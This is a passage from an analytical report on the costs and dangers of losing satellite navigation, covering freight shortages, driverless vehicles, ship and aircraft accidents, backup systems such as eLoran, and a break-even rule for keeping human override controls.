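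One of the study's reasons for optimism is out of date. Mason and colleagues set aside RTI's estimated losses in mobile networks because most American masts then needed only a steady frequency, which they could keep for weeks or months without GPS. Operators have since built many 5G masts that need the exact time. Governments also cannot assume that companies will buy good enough backup clocks themselves. London Economics' *Resilient Time Dissemination* found signs that a company's own savings from such clocks are too small to reflect the cost of a failure to everyone else.

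Estimates for whole continents are scarcer. ESA put the cost of a seven-day loss of satellite communications in its member states at €10.2 billion to €20 billion, with more than 90 percent of it in the maritime sector. That estimate covers satellites that carry calls and data, not the loss of satellite navigation. Adding up national figures would not give a global one, because countries differ in how much they use GNSS and would also lose trade with one another.

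### Deaths and knock-on failures

The money totals are a poor guide to how many people would die. O'Connor and colleagues chose not to estimate the value of lives that emergency services save with GPS. Mason and colleagues did, and put the national cost of slower emergency responses at $11 million to $72 million a day. They value a life at $9.8 million, so that would be one to seven deaths a day if the whole cost came from deaths. The British estimate for emergency services is about £500 million a day, although Britain has a fifth of the population of the United States. It includes the cost of extra staff as well as slower responses, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The number of deaths is therefore among the least certain parts of any estimate.

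Knock-on failures are mostly missing from the estimates too. A factory that keeps only a few hours' worth of parts may stop when one container is late, and its customers may then stop as well. Mason and colleagues left such effects out, but suggested that including them might at most double the total and that companies would recover some of the loss by rescheduling work. Multipliers of that size come from ordinary economic data and may be far too low when the scarce item has no substitute, for example if a water company runs out of disinfectant.

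The British study treats the outage as an isolated event and assumes that existing backups work as planned. Flytkjær and Sabri acknowledge that a severe solar storm might also cut the power supply and other satellite services. They took what experts in each industry told them at face value and warn that some may have been reluctant to admit a weakness.

At ports, the harm from an outage depends heavily on whether people can still do the work. Flytkjær and Sabri assume that automatic cranes would shut down with no alternative. Mason and colleagues reply that operators can switch semi-automated cranes to manual control and that most large ports could work longer hours. They may both be right about different cranes. A port that has removed the cabs and let its drivers go cannot switch to manual control, even if it works longer hours.

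### What automation changes

The studies mostly describe transport with people at the controls. Mason and colleagues note that American lorry drivers managed without GPS for decades, and they report that no automated road vehicle depended on GPS alone to stay safely on the road. They also warn that the real danger might come later, if companies rely on a single system or remove safety margins to save money. A move to driverless freight could lead companies to do both.

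The harm from stopped vehicles is roughly a product:

harm = V × a × g × n × d × h

V is the number of vehicles in service, and a is the share of them that drive themselves. g is the share of self-driving vehicles that need GNSS, directly or through the mobile network, and n is the share of those that have no fallback lasting through the outage. The outage lasts d days, and h is the harm per stopped vehicle per day.

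The table applies this to freight in the United States, which has roughly three million heavy lorries that pull trailers. The other numbers are assumptions chosen to show how the result depends on them.

| Factor | Today | Mostly driverless, good fallbacks | Mostly driverless, poor fallbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share driverless (a) | 1 in 3,000 | 80% | 80% |
| Share of those needing GNSS (g) | 50% | 50% | 90% |
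| Share of those without a lasting fallback (n) | 20% | 20% | 90% |
| Lorries stopped | 100 | 240,000 | 1.94 million |
| Duration (d) | 3 days | 3 days | 3 days |
| Harm per lorry per day (h) | $1,000 | $1,000 | $5,000 |
| Total harm | $0.3 million | $720 million | $29 billion |

Today's driverless lorries and robotaxis would add little to the total. If the world had 20,000 robotaxis and all of them stopped, the loss at the same $1,000 per vehicle per day would be $20 million a day, or 2 percent of RTI's figure for the United States alone. Leaving aside local harm such as blocked ambulances, the largest loss from automation today would probably be on farms. RTI International's *Analyzing the Importance of the Global Positioning System Throughout the U.S. Economy* suggests that the damage to farming could exceed that from gridlock in transport and communications.

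The two future cases have the same number of driverless lorries, but the harm is 40 times greater when fallbacks are poor. Eight times as many lorries stop (65 percent rather than 8 percent), and each one does more harm because the remaining lorries have little spare capacity. When only 8 percent stop, the others can work longer and carry the most urgent loads. With poor fallbacks, the loss is almost $10 billion a day, the bottom of Parolini's range, so an estimate that looks too high for today's economy could become realistic.

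The factors also depend on one another. A longer outage raises n, because a lorry that can drive by its map may still have to stop after a day or two, when the mobile network fails. It raises h as well, because customers use up their stocks. So an outage that lasts twice as long can do far more than twice the harm.

### From stopped freight to shortages

When deliveries fall, shops, filling stations and hospitals live off their stocks. With purchases and deliveries measured as shares of normal daily sales, the time until a stock runs out is

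days until empty = days of stock ÷ (purchases − deliveries)

In a mild disruption, panic buying can do more damage than missed lorry deliveries. A filling station that holds two days of fuel runs dry in about three days if deliveries fall by 65 percent. If they fall by only 8 percent, it lasts 25 days, long enough for most outages to end. But if deliveries fall by 8 percent and worried drivers buy 50 percent more fuel than usual, the station runs dry in about three and a half days.

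Studies of road freight suggest that stopping it completely would be dangerous within a week. Alan McKinnon, a British logistics researcher, argued in 2006 that a week without lorries would cause a deep economic and social crisis in Britain. In a timeline from the American Trucking Associations, an industry lobby group, hospitals run short of basic supplies within a day, serious food shortages occur within about three days, and most car travel ends within a week for lack of fuel. The group has an interest in showing how much the United States needs lorries, and both scenarios assume that nearly all lorries stop.

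Real disruptions support the general order of events. In September 2000, protesters blockaded British refineries and fuel depots. Within about a week, thousands of filling stations had closed, some supermarkets were rationing food, and hospitals had cancelled operations. Brazilian lorry drivers went on strike for about ten days in May 2018. Airports ran out of fuel, and tens of millions of chickens died because their feed did not arrive. Neither country came close to famine, and deliveries recovered soon after each disruption ended.

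Food, fuel and medicine would run short at different rates. Fuel tends to go first, since filling stations have small tanks and the sight of queues prompts more drivers to fill up. Fresh food follows within days, but households and warehouses hold enough tinned and dry food to last longer. Pharmacies and wholesalers often have weeks of common medicines, but some medical supplies must be delivered within hours. The radioactive fluorine used in cancer scans, for example, loses half its radioactivity in less than two hours.

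A government could reduce the harm by reserving the remaining lorries for essential goods. If food, fuel and medicine needed 30 percent of normal freight capacity, the 35 percent left in the worst case above would just cover them, provided that the working lorries were in the right places and could carry the right loads (a refrigerated trailer cannot deliver petrol, for example). The plan would also fail if the remaining lorries ran out of fuel in the first few days, so they would need to get fuel before private cars.

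### Conditions for a global disaster

Four things would have to be true together for stopped vehicles to cause severe shortages across much of the world:

1. The cause reaches several continents. Jammers on the ground cannot do that, but a severe solar storm could, and so could a fault in software that most vehicle manufacturers share.
2. The outage lasts longer than both the vehicles' fallbacks and the stocks of essential goods, which probably means at least a week.
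3. Most freight in many large economies is driverless, needs GNSS and has no other way to continue.
4. Too few human drivers and manually driven vehicles remain to carry essential goods.

No large economy meets the third condition today, and the fourth is far from being met. The second is doubtful even for a storm as strong as the one in 1859, since the expected outage is one to three days. A storm that strong might also cut electricity over large areas, stopping fuel pumps and vehicle chargers. Restoring satellite navigation would then not be enough to get freight moving.

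Losing the signal does not in itself damage a vehicle, so most lorries could resume work within hours of the signal's return, although clearing the backlog would take longer. Recovery would be much slower if whatever caused the outage had also destroyed satellites or corrupted the vehicles' software.

A regional outage can still disrupt trade around the world. In March 2021 a container ship blocked the Suez Canal, which carries about 12 percent of world trade, for six days. Goods arrived late on several continents, but there was no general shortage of food. Container traffic is concentrated in a few ports. Four American ports account for 81 percent of the port losses in RTI's estimate, so jamming around a few highly automated ports could delay goods for countries whose own signals were working normally. A small island state would be most exposed if it imported most of its food through one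 such port and had nowhere else to unload it.

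## Human override and technical backups compared

A port that has kept its crane drivers can keep unloading when GPS fails. Whether people are as useful in a moving vehicle depends on how soon they notice the failure and what else they can use to navigate. Most of the evidence comes from ships and aircraft, where crews already lose satellite signals every day.

### Accidents after a loss of satellite navigation

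The most thoroughly investigated case began with a faulty receiver rather than jamming. On 22 October 2023, the ferry *Marco Polo* was sailing along the Swedish coast with 75 people on board. The Swedish Accident Investigation Authority's *MARCO POLO* (2025) reports that the GPS receiver feeding the navigation system lost its position at 2 am, during a change of watch. Alarms sounded repeatedly for ten minutes, but the crew only acknowledged them. The electronic chart had switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, speed and heading.

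For the next three hours the chart showed the ferry on its planned route. The calculation included a drift of two degrees to the right, but the ship was drifting two or three degrees to the left. Over two hours at 17 knots, an error of four and a half degrees adds up to about 5 kilometres. At 5:13 am the ferry slid over a shoal in poor visibility and continued at the same speed. Eleven minutes later it ran hard aground. Nobody was hurt, but heavy fuel oil leaked into the bay. The master believed he was drifting in water 30 metres deep, and realised his mistake nearly an hour and a half later, after a rescue coordinator ashore asked him to check a paper chart.

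The crew could have avoided the accident with equipment already on the bridge. They could have switched to a second GPS receiver, which was working. The radar picture was unaffected, and one radar marked its position as dead reckoned. The echo sounder, which would have shown the water getting shallower, was off. The investigators blamed inadequate procedures for navigating after a GPS loss and the crew's reliance on a single method. The crew had full control of the ship and three hours to act, so the case is better evidence about attention than about reaction times. Jamming would probably have disabled the second receiver as well, but the radar would still have shown the island of Hanö on the wrong side of the ship.

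Such a mistake can happen even with a pilot aboard who knows the area. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Near grounding of Rosco Poplar* (2024) examines how a ship nearly hit a reef off Queensland in May 2022. According to gCaptain's *Near Grounding Incident in Great Barrier Reef Attributed to GPS Malfunction*, the investigation found that the master and the pilot had not agreed who would watch what, and that other tasks had distracted the second mate from the lookout.

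The evidence is weaker for the two accidents of 2025 that people most often blame on deliberate interference. On 10 May the container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground near Jeddah, in the Red Sea. *Pole Star Confirms GPS Interference Caused MSC ANTONIA Grounding* (Schuler, 2025) reports that Pole Star Global, a ship-tracking company, concluded that false signals had given the crew a wrong position. The company calls this jamming, but false signals are spoofing. The shipping line, MSC, had not publicly confirmed Pole Star's conclusion, according to Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing*. Tracking data can show that a ship was broadcasting false positions, but not whether the officers believed those positions or looked at the radar.

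The oil tankers *Front Eagle* and *Adalynn* collided near the Strait of Hormuz on 17 June 2025, during the war between Israel and Iran. Lloyd's List reported that interference had affected *Front Eagle*'s broadcast position two days earlier, but the ship's owner, Frontline, called the collision a navigational incident unconnected with the conflict. MarineLink's *UAE Cites "Navigational Error" as Crash Cause Near Strait of Hormuz* (2025) reports that the energy ministry of the United Arab Emirates, relying on preliminary information, also blamed a misjudgement by one of the ships. Interference remains a possible cause, because Frontline had an interest in playing down the war and a false position can lead to a misjudgement, but no published investigation has established it.

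In Yachting Monthly's *Navigating blind* (2026), Ramsey Faragher, head of the Royal Institute of Navigation, attributes two groundings and one collision in 2025 to interference and puts their total cost at nearly $100 million. If the collision he means is the one between the tankers, he is more certain than the officials were that interference caused it.

#### The New Mexico crash

Shortly after midnight on 14 May 2026, an air ambulance on its way to collect a patient in Ruidoso, New Mexico, flew into a mountain, killing all four people on board. The US military was jamming GPS in the area at the time and had warned pilots in advance. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026), by the US National Transportation Safety Board, gives this sequence:

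- *00:00.* A controller told the crew that they were 1,000 feet too high. The pilot replied that the aircraft had lost GPS and asked for a heading.
- *00:01.* The controller gave a heading and asked a supervisor to have the jamming stopped. The pilot then asked to land using radio beams from the ground instead of satellites.
- *About 00:05.* The supervisor contacted the military. By 00:08 the aircraft's position broadcasts were back to normal.
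- *00:08.* The crew said they could see Ruidoso, and the controller cleared them to approach by sight.
- *About 00:10.* The supervisor told the military that it could resume jamming.
- *About 00:15.* The aircraft hit the Capitan Mountains, about 250 feet below the highest point.

The human backups worked at first. The pilots noticed the loss, the controller guided them, and they chose an approach that didn't need GPS. The flight became dangerous when they switched to flying by sight on a moonless night, with an unlit mountain range between them and the airport. The radio beams might not have been usable either, because both instrument approaches at Ruidoso required a local air-pressure reading and the airport's automated weather service was out of order.

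The NTSB has not determined the cause of the crash. The US Department of the Interior's *GPS Interference Testing* (2026), a safety bulletin, treats the jamming as a possible contributor to the crew's loss of navigation. UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *NTSB Investigates GPS Jamming in New Mexico Plane Crash* (2026) calls the preliminary report the first in which the NTSB has found jamming to be a factor. That overstates the findings, which establish that the jamming disabled the aircraft's GPS but not why the aircraft hit the mountain. Funk (2026), in *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS system before it crashed*, cites experts who think the pilots should have been able to land without GPS, and expects the final report in 2027.

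Getting the jamming stopped was also a kind of override. Pilots call the request "stop buzzer", and their association has recommended it since 2019, according to AOPA's *GPS jamming active when King Air struck mountain*. On this flight, the broadcasts recovered about six minutes after the controller's request. The request works only if the jammer's owner is willing to cooperate.

### Crews who continued safely

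These accidents are few compared with the number of crews who lose satellite navigation. FlightSafety's *GNSS Interference* notes that in June 2025 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reported an average of 900 spoofing reports a day worldwide, a rate of about 330,000 a year. In The Maritime Executive's *GPS Jamming Can Be Solved With Existing Satcom Signals*, Zak Kassas, an engineer who works on alternatives to GPS, names one disaster linked to interference, the crash of Azerbaijan Airlines Flight 8243, which killed 38 people in December 2024. But a Russian air-defence weapon had hit that aircraft, so it could still have crashed even if its navigation had worked perfectly.

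At sea, even Faragher's three accidents are few for 2025, when Windward counted thousands of affected ships in the last quarter alone. Windward reported that merchant ships kept passing through the Strait of Hormuz during the June war, although daily passages fell from 147 to 111 within a week. Some owners may have stayed away because of missiles rather than jamming.

These counts overstate how well people cope. Many reports describe a brief disturbance in open sea or high in the air, where the crew had to do very little. Accident investigators may also miss interference that left no trace. Some of the safety came from ships not sailing, and an aircraft already in flight can't stop and wait in the same way. In October 2025, for example, Qatar restricted sailing at night because of disruption that RICS's *Geospatial Professional Practice Update & Latest Regional Developments* (2026) calls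 "unprecedented".

Even so, crews usually cope with losing satellite navigation because they have other ways to find their position, such as ground beacons for aircraft and radar for ships. The Nautical Institute's *GNSS disruption* advises navigators to treat all four satellite systems as one source and to check it constantly against another. The *Marco Polo*'s officers had the equipment to make these checks but did not make them routinely.

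Losing GPS also makes checking harder just when the crew needs to check. Arora (2026) explains in *GNSS disruption at sea* that GNSS data go to the electronic chart, the autopilot, the radar overlay and other equipment. The Nautical Institute's *Staying alert to jamming and spoofing* reports that when organisers of live trials cut off the signal, one system after another raised an alarm, and the noise temporarily overwhelmed the crews. A display that identified the lost signal as the common cause of the alarms would help. ClassNK, a Japanese body that sets technical standards for ships, revised its guidelines on 20 October 2026 to cover equipment that detects jamming and spoofing and warns the crew, according to PortNews.

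Practice is the other remedy. On 1 October 2026 the UK Maritime and Coastguard Agency advised mariners to practise fixing their position by radar, sight, the stars and dead reckoning. The National reports that the agency also wants shipping companies and ports to work out how they would operate without GPS, and that seafarers are getting more training in signalling with flashing lights. The advice addresses the weakness that put the *Marco Polo* on a shoal, although dead reckoning alone would not have helped because the ferry's chart was already using it.

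### What a person can add in each vehicle

A person who could override the automation has to be there, know where the vehicle is or at least what surrounds it, and act correctly in time. The share of harm that an override prevents is therefore roughly

share averted = P(present) × P(informed, if present) × P(acts correctly in time, if informed)

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a competent driver is present in 90 percent of private cars, can see the road well enough in 90 percent of those cases, and then acts correctly half the time. Human override would then avert about 40 percent of the harm. On a crewless ship, a remote master may always be on duty but have a working link in only one outage out of five. If he also acts correctly half the time, override would avert 10 percent of the harm. A skilled person working remotely can therefore avert a smaller share of the harm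 than an ordinary person in the vehicle.

The table compares vehicle types during a long loss of GNSS. "Value" means how much of the remaining harm a human override could prevent once the automation can no longer handle the loss.

| Vehicle | Who could use an override | What that person depends on | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private car with manual controls | The owner, if fit to drive | Sight of the road | High after a stop, uncertain at speed |
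| Robotaxi with manual controls | A passenger, police or roadside crew | Sight, and permission to drive | Moderate after a stop |
| Robotaxi without manual controls | Remote staff or a roadside crew | Mobile network, or clear roads for the crew | Low once the network fails |
| Driverless lorry | Remote staff or a relief driver | Mobile network, or transport to the lorry | Low at first, higher if relief drivers exist |
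| Delivery drone | A remote pilot | Radio link and cameras | Low when many drones need help |
| Airliner | Two trained pilots | Inertial units, ground beacons and controllers | High |
| Crewed ship | Officers on the bridge | Radar, compass and sight | High if they practise |
| Crewless ship | A remote master | A satellite link that often needs GNSS | Low far from land |
| Train with a driver | The driver | Signals, rules and voice radio | High, though mostly at the price of delay |
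| Farm machine | The farmer | Sight of the field | Small for safety, larger for the harvest |

Cars are unusual because a driver who can see the lane, the kerb and the other traffic can drive safely while lost. The pilots in New Mexico could see the town, but they needed to know the position of a mountain they couldn't see. People on ships and aircraft therefore need instruments that keep working during an outage as much as they need controls.

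For robotaxis and driverless lorries, the case for an override depends on how they fail. If map matching works, a loss of GNSS may not stop them. If they do stop, the cause will probably be the mobile network or a software fault they share, and the remote staff may be unreachable for the same reason. If a robotaxi has a steering wheel, a licensed passenger could move it within a minute. A driverless lorry has no passenger, so its owner would have to find a driver, get them to the lorry and provide working controls. A freight company could prepare by keeping cabs on its lorries and a list of people licensed to drive them. Both would cost money every year, and the drivers would need practice.

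When a drone loses satellite navigation, a remote pilot has very little time to act before the wind carries it off course, and a pilot overseeing twenty drones can steer only one at a time. An automatic landing guided by a camera is a better plan, and the pilot can choose among landing places if the link to the drone still works.

Some ships use computer-controlled thrusters to hold their position beside an oil platform or over a cable. The marine contractors' association, IMCA, updated its guidance for these ships in *GNSS jamming and spoofing* (2026) because interference with satellite navigation has become routine in several regions. An operator on board can take over the thrusters, but has minutes at most to do so when the ship is close to a platform. Engineers usually provide a second position reference that doesn't use satellites, such as a laser aimed at the platform, so that the operator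 doesn't have to take over.

People can lose their communications along with their navigation. The UK government's *The growing risks to maritime safety*, an open letter to the shipping industry, points out that the worldwide distress system for ships also needs precise time from GNSS. Controllers can help only a limited number of crews at once. The controller who helped the air ambulance was also dealing with three other aircraft that had lost GPS, and one of those crews had trouble identifying a ground beacon. If thirty crews had asked for headings at once, some would have had to wait.

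### Technical backups

A technical backup can be ready in every vehicle at once and, unlike a human driver, is not affected by boredom. But each one replaces only part of what satellites provide, and many give position but not time. The figures in the table are typical values, and costs vary widely.

| Backup | Accuracy | Where it works | Approximate cost | Status in late 2026 | Protects time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
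| eLoran | 10 to 20 metres near a correction station, often 100 metres or more elsewhere | Within roughly 1,000 km of several transmitters | Tens of millions of pounds for a national network, plus receivers | Britain plans full service in stages from 2030 | Yes, well within a microsecond with corrections |
| Existing low-orbit signals | Tens of metres | Worldwide | Receiver and subscription | On sale, mostly for timing | Yes |
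| New low-orbit navigation satellites | Designers aim for better than a metre | Worldwide once complete | Hundreds of satellites | Early testing | Yes, if the satellites have independent time |
| Signal authentication | Same as GNSS | Wherever GNSS works | Free signal, but receivers must support it | Galileo has offered it since 2025 | Against forged data only |
| Directional antennas | Same as GNSS | Wherever some clean signal remains | Thousands of dollars or more | Common in armed forces, rare on cars | Yes |
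| Inertial units | Starts exact, then drifts | Anywhere | From a few dollars to over $100,000 | Standard equipment | No |
| Map matching | Centimetres to decimetres | Mapped places that still match the map | Sensors and map upkeep | Standard on robotaxis | No |
| Aircraft beacons | Hundreds of metres en route, metres near the runway | In line of sight, up to about 370 km at cruising height | Often around a million dollars a site | In use, but fewer than before | No |

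#### eLoran

eLoran uses large transmitters on land that send pulses at 100 kHz. The receiver compares the arrival times of pulses from several stations, much as a GNSS receiver does with satellites. Waves at this frequency follow the curve of the Earth and arrive far stronger than signals from space. They are also three kilometres long, so an efficient jammer needs an enormous aerial and would be hard to hide in a van. The waves slow down over land by an amount that depends on the soil, which is why eLoran needs local corrections to reach its best accuracy.

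An accuracy of 10 metres is enough for a ship approaching a harbour, an aircraft en route or a robotaxi finding which part of its map to search, but not for keeping a car in its lane or steering a tractor along a row. The system's greatest value to automated vehicles may be indirect, because it can keep mobile phone masts synchronised after their clocks would otherwise have drifted too far.

Britain gave up eLoran but is now rebuilding it, and until the service returns, British ships cannot use it as a backup. The United States switched off its older Loran network in 2010, and most European transmitters closed at the end of 2015. The British government set aside roughly £70 million for eLoran in late 2025. IFSMA, the international federation of shipmasters' associations, reports that current funding will provide full service in England, Wales and the Channel by 2030, and in Scotland, Ireland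 and the North Sea from 2032. A partnership with France may bring these dates forward.

#### Low-orbit satellites

A satellite that orbits 1,000 kilometres up is about 20 times closer than a GPS satellite, so it can deliver a much stronger signal. The distance at which a jammer can block a receiver shrinks with the square root of the signal strength:

jamming range ∝ 1/√(signal strength)

A signal 100 times stronger cuts a jammer's range from, say, 30 kilometres to 3. But each satellite in low orbit covers only a small part of the Earth, so continuous coverage needs hundreds of them. Xona, whose test satellite measured interference from orbit, is building such a network. The Iridium telephone satellites already broadcast a timing and positioning signal strong enough to work inside many buildings.

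RNTF notes that many satellites in low orbit rely on GPS themselves and can lose it above jammed regions, so a low-orbit backup is not necessarily independent of GPS. If it takes its time from GPS, it would keep working after losing the signal only as long as its own clock stayed accurate. Buyers should ask how many days the satellites can operate without GPS, or whether ground stations can supply the time instead.

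Receivers can also use signals designed for other purposes. In 2021 Kassas and his colleagues located a stationary aerial to within about 8 metres by tracking SpaceX's Starlink internet satellites, without the company's help. The method requires no spending on transmitters. But a vehicle company would depend on a signal that SpaceX could change at any time, and much work would remain between this test with a fixed aerial and a certified receiver on a lorry.

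#### Authentication and antennas

Galileo's authentication attaches a code to the orbit and time data that each satellite broadcasts, and releases the key to check that code a little later, so a forger does not have the key in time to produce a valid code. The receiver needs only a software update or a newer chip, and a clock that is right to within about half a minute. It can reject forged orbital data, but an attacker can still record genuine signals and rebroadcast them with a delay, which shifts the calculated position or time. Authentication also does not prevent jamming. GPS had no equivalent in regular civil service.

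A directional antenna combines several small aerials to cancel signals coming from the direction of a jammer. If the antenna weakens the jamming a thousandfold, the jammer has to be about 32 times closer to have the same effect. An antenna with N aerials can generally cancel N − 1 jammers, so one with four aerials may fail against five jammers. PortNews reports that Kian Bostani Nezhad, who made the SAT-JAM map, urges shipping companies to follow developments in these antennas. They suit ships and airliners better than cheap cars, since equipment that costs $10,000 is easy to justify on a ship.

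Ordinary receivers also differ in when they fail. On the air ambulance in New Mexico, a separate flight-tracking device recorded GPS positions until moments before the crash, while the aircraft's position broadcasts had long gaps. The pilots may have had no way to see the tracker's data, but its record suggests that a second receiver of a different design, in a different place, can sometimes keep working when the first does not.

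#### Beacons and a place to land

Aircraft beacons are the most mature backup. To measure its distance from a beacon, an aircraft sends a radio pulse, the beacon replies after a fixed delay, and the aircraft calculates the distance from the round-trip time. Distances from two beacons leave two possible positions, and the flight computer can usually determine which is correct.

The FAA has been closing some older beacons because most pilots now prefer GPS. It intends to keep enough for an aircraft over the mainland United States to find a suitable airport within 100 nautical miles (185 kilometres). That is a sensible minimum for a single aircraft in trouble, but in a national outage those airports would have to handle all the traffic. Pilots would also need to remember how to tune the beacons.

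### The break-even rule

Backups of both kinds help only during an outage, while some overrides endanger people every day. A simple rule puts both effects in the same unit. Keep an override if

p × D × s > C

Here p is the yearly probability of an outage, D is the number of deaths that outage would cause without the override, s is the share of those deaths that the override averts, and C is the number of deaths a year that it causes in ordinary use. With a 1 percent chance of an outage, 1,000 deaths and a share of 20 percent,

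0.01 × 1,000 × 0.20 = 2 lives a year

An override that causes one death a year passes this test, and one that causes three fails it.

Saving two lives a year with an override does not justify much routine manual driving. Suppose that human drivers cause 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, the American rate for 2025, and software would cause a quarter as many. Each 100 million miles driven by hand then causes 0.825 extra deaths, so about 240 million miles of manual driving a year would cancel the benefit. Americans drive some 3.3 trillion miles a year. If they drove even one mile in 10,000 by hand to keep the override available, the extra deaths would outnumber the lives it saves. Controls that stay locked until the car has stopped would cause far fewer deaths and might keep much of the benefit.

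#### How the three views would fill in the numbers

The table gives one possible set of inputs for each view. The figures are invented to show how people can accept the rule and still disagree.

| Input | Keep manual controls | Remove manual controls | Limited override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly probability of an outage (p) | 3% | 0.3% | 1% |
| Deaths without the override (D) | 5,000 | 200 | 1,000 |
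| Share averted (s) | 40% | 5% | 15% |
| Lives saved per year | 60 | 0.03 | 1.5 |
| Deaths caused per year (C) | 20 | 50 | 0.2 |
| Result | Keep | Remove | Keep |

Someone who wants to keep the steering wheel would argue that jamming is already routine and that a switch to driverless freight would make a long outage far more deadly. The many crews who continued safely are evidence for a high value of s, but those crews were trained and at work. The same person might also object that the rule counts only deaths, and leaves out the freedom to travel as one chooses and the question of who should be held responsible for a crash.

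An opponent of manual controls would reply that no satellite outage has yet killed people on this scale. The GLONASS failure of 2014 and the Galileo outage of 2019 each affected most or all of a constellation, but traffic continued. The UK Cabinet Office's *Loss of Positioning, Navigation and Timing (PNT) services* plans for a system failure that could halt transport, but this scenario is a reasonable worst case rather than a forecast. p and D must describe the same event, because combining the chance of any outage with the deaths from the worst one would greatly exaggerate the benefit. The opponent would also set s low, because a passenger who has not driven for years is unlike an airline pilot or a ship's officer.

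Supporters of a limited override would mostly dispute the value of C. They can choose a design that causes few deaths, such as a stop button or controls that unlock at a standstill, and accept that it also saves fewer people. But they have to include the risk of attack. If an intruder had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of misusing a remote override to kill 500 people, C would rise by half a death a year. The limited override in the table would still pass, by 1.5 to 0.7.

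#### When the inputs are linked

Multiplying averages can mislead when the worst outages are also the ones in which the override works least well. Suppose that half of all outages are mild, causing 100 deaths, of which remote staff could avert 35 percent. The other half also bring down the mobile network and cause 1,900 deaths, of which the staff could avert 5 percent. The averages are still 1,000 deaths and 20 percent, which suggests 200 lives saved per outage. The correct figure is

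½ × 100 × 0.35 + ½ × 1,900 × 0.05 = 65

With a 1 percent chance of an outage, the benefit falls from 2 lives saved a year to 0.65. Override by a person on board may lose less of this benefit because it needs no network, but a person able to drive one stranded car could not clear a road full of empty ones.

Technical backups also reduce the number of lives an override saves. If they prevent 80 percent of the deaths before anybody has to intervene, D falls from 1,000 to 200 and the override saves 0.4 lives a year instead of 2. The override keeps more of its value if it works in the conditions where the backup fails. For instance, map matching fails when snow hides the landmarks, but a driver can often still follow the car in front.

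A technical backup mainly costs money. With p at 1 percent and D at 1,000, an average of ten people a year would die without any protection. At $9.8 million a life, the value Mason and colleagues used, a backup that averts half of those deaths is worth $49 million a year. The transmitters for eLoran could easily cost less than that, but fitting a $200 receiver to each of three million lorries would cost $600 million, or $60 million a year over ten years, slightly more than the value of the lives saved. If the outage lasted a week and cost the economy $1 billion a day, averting half of that loss would be worth another $35 million a year on average, which would raise the total benefit above the cost of the receivers.
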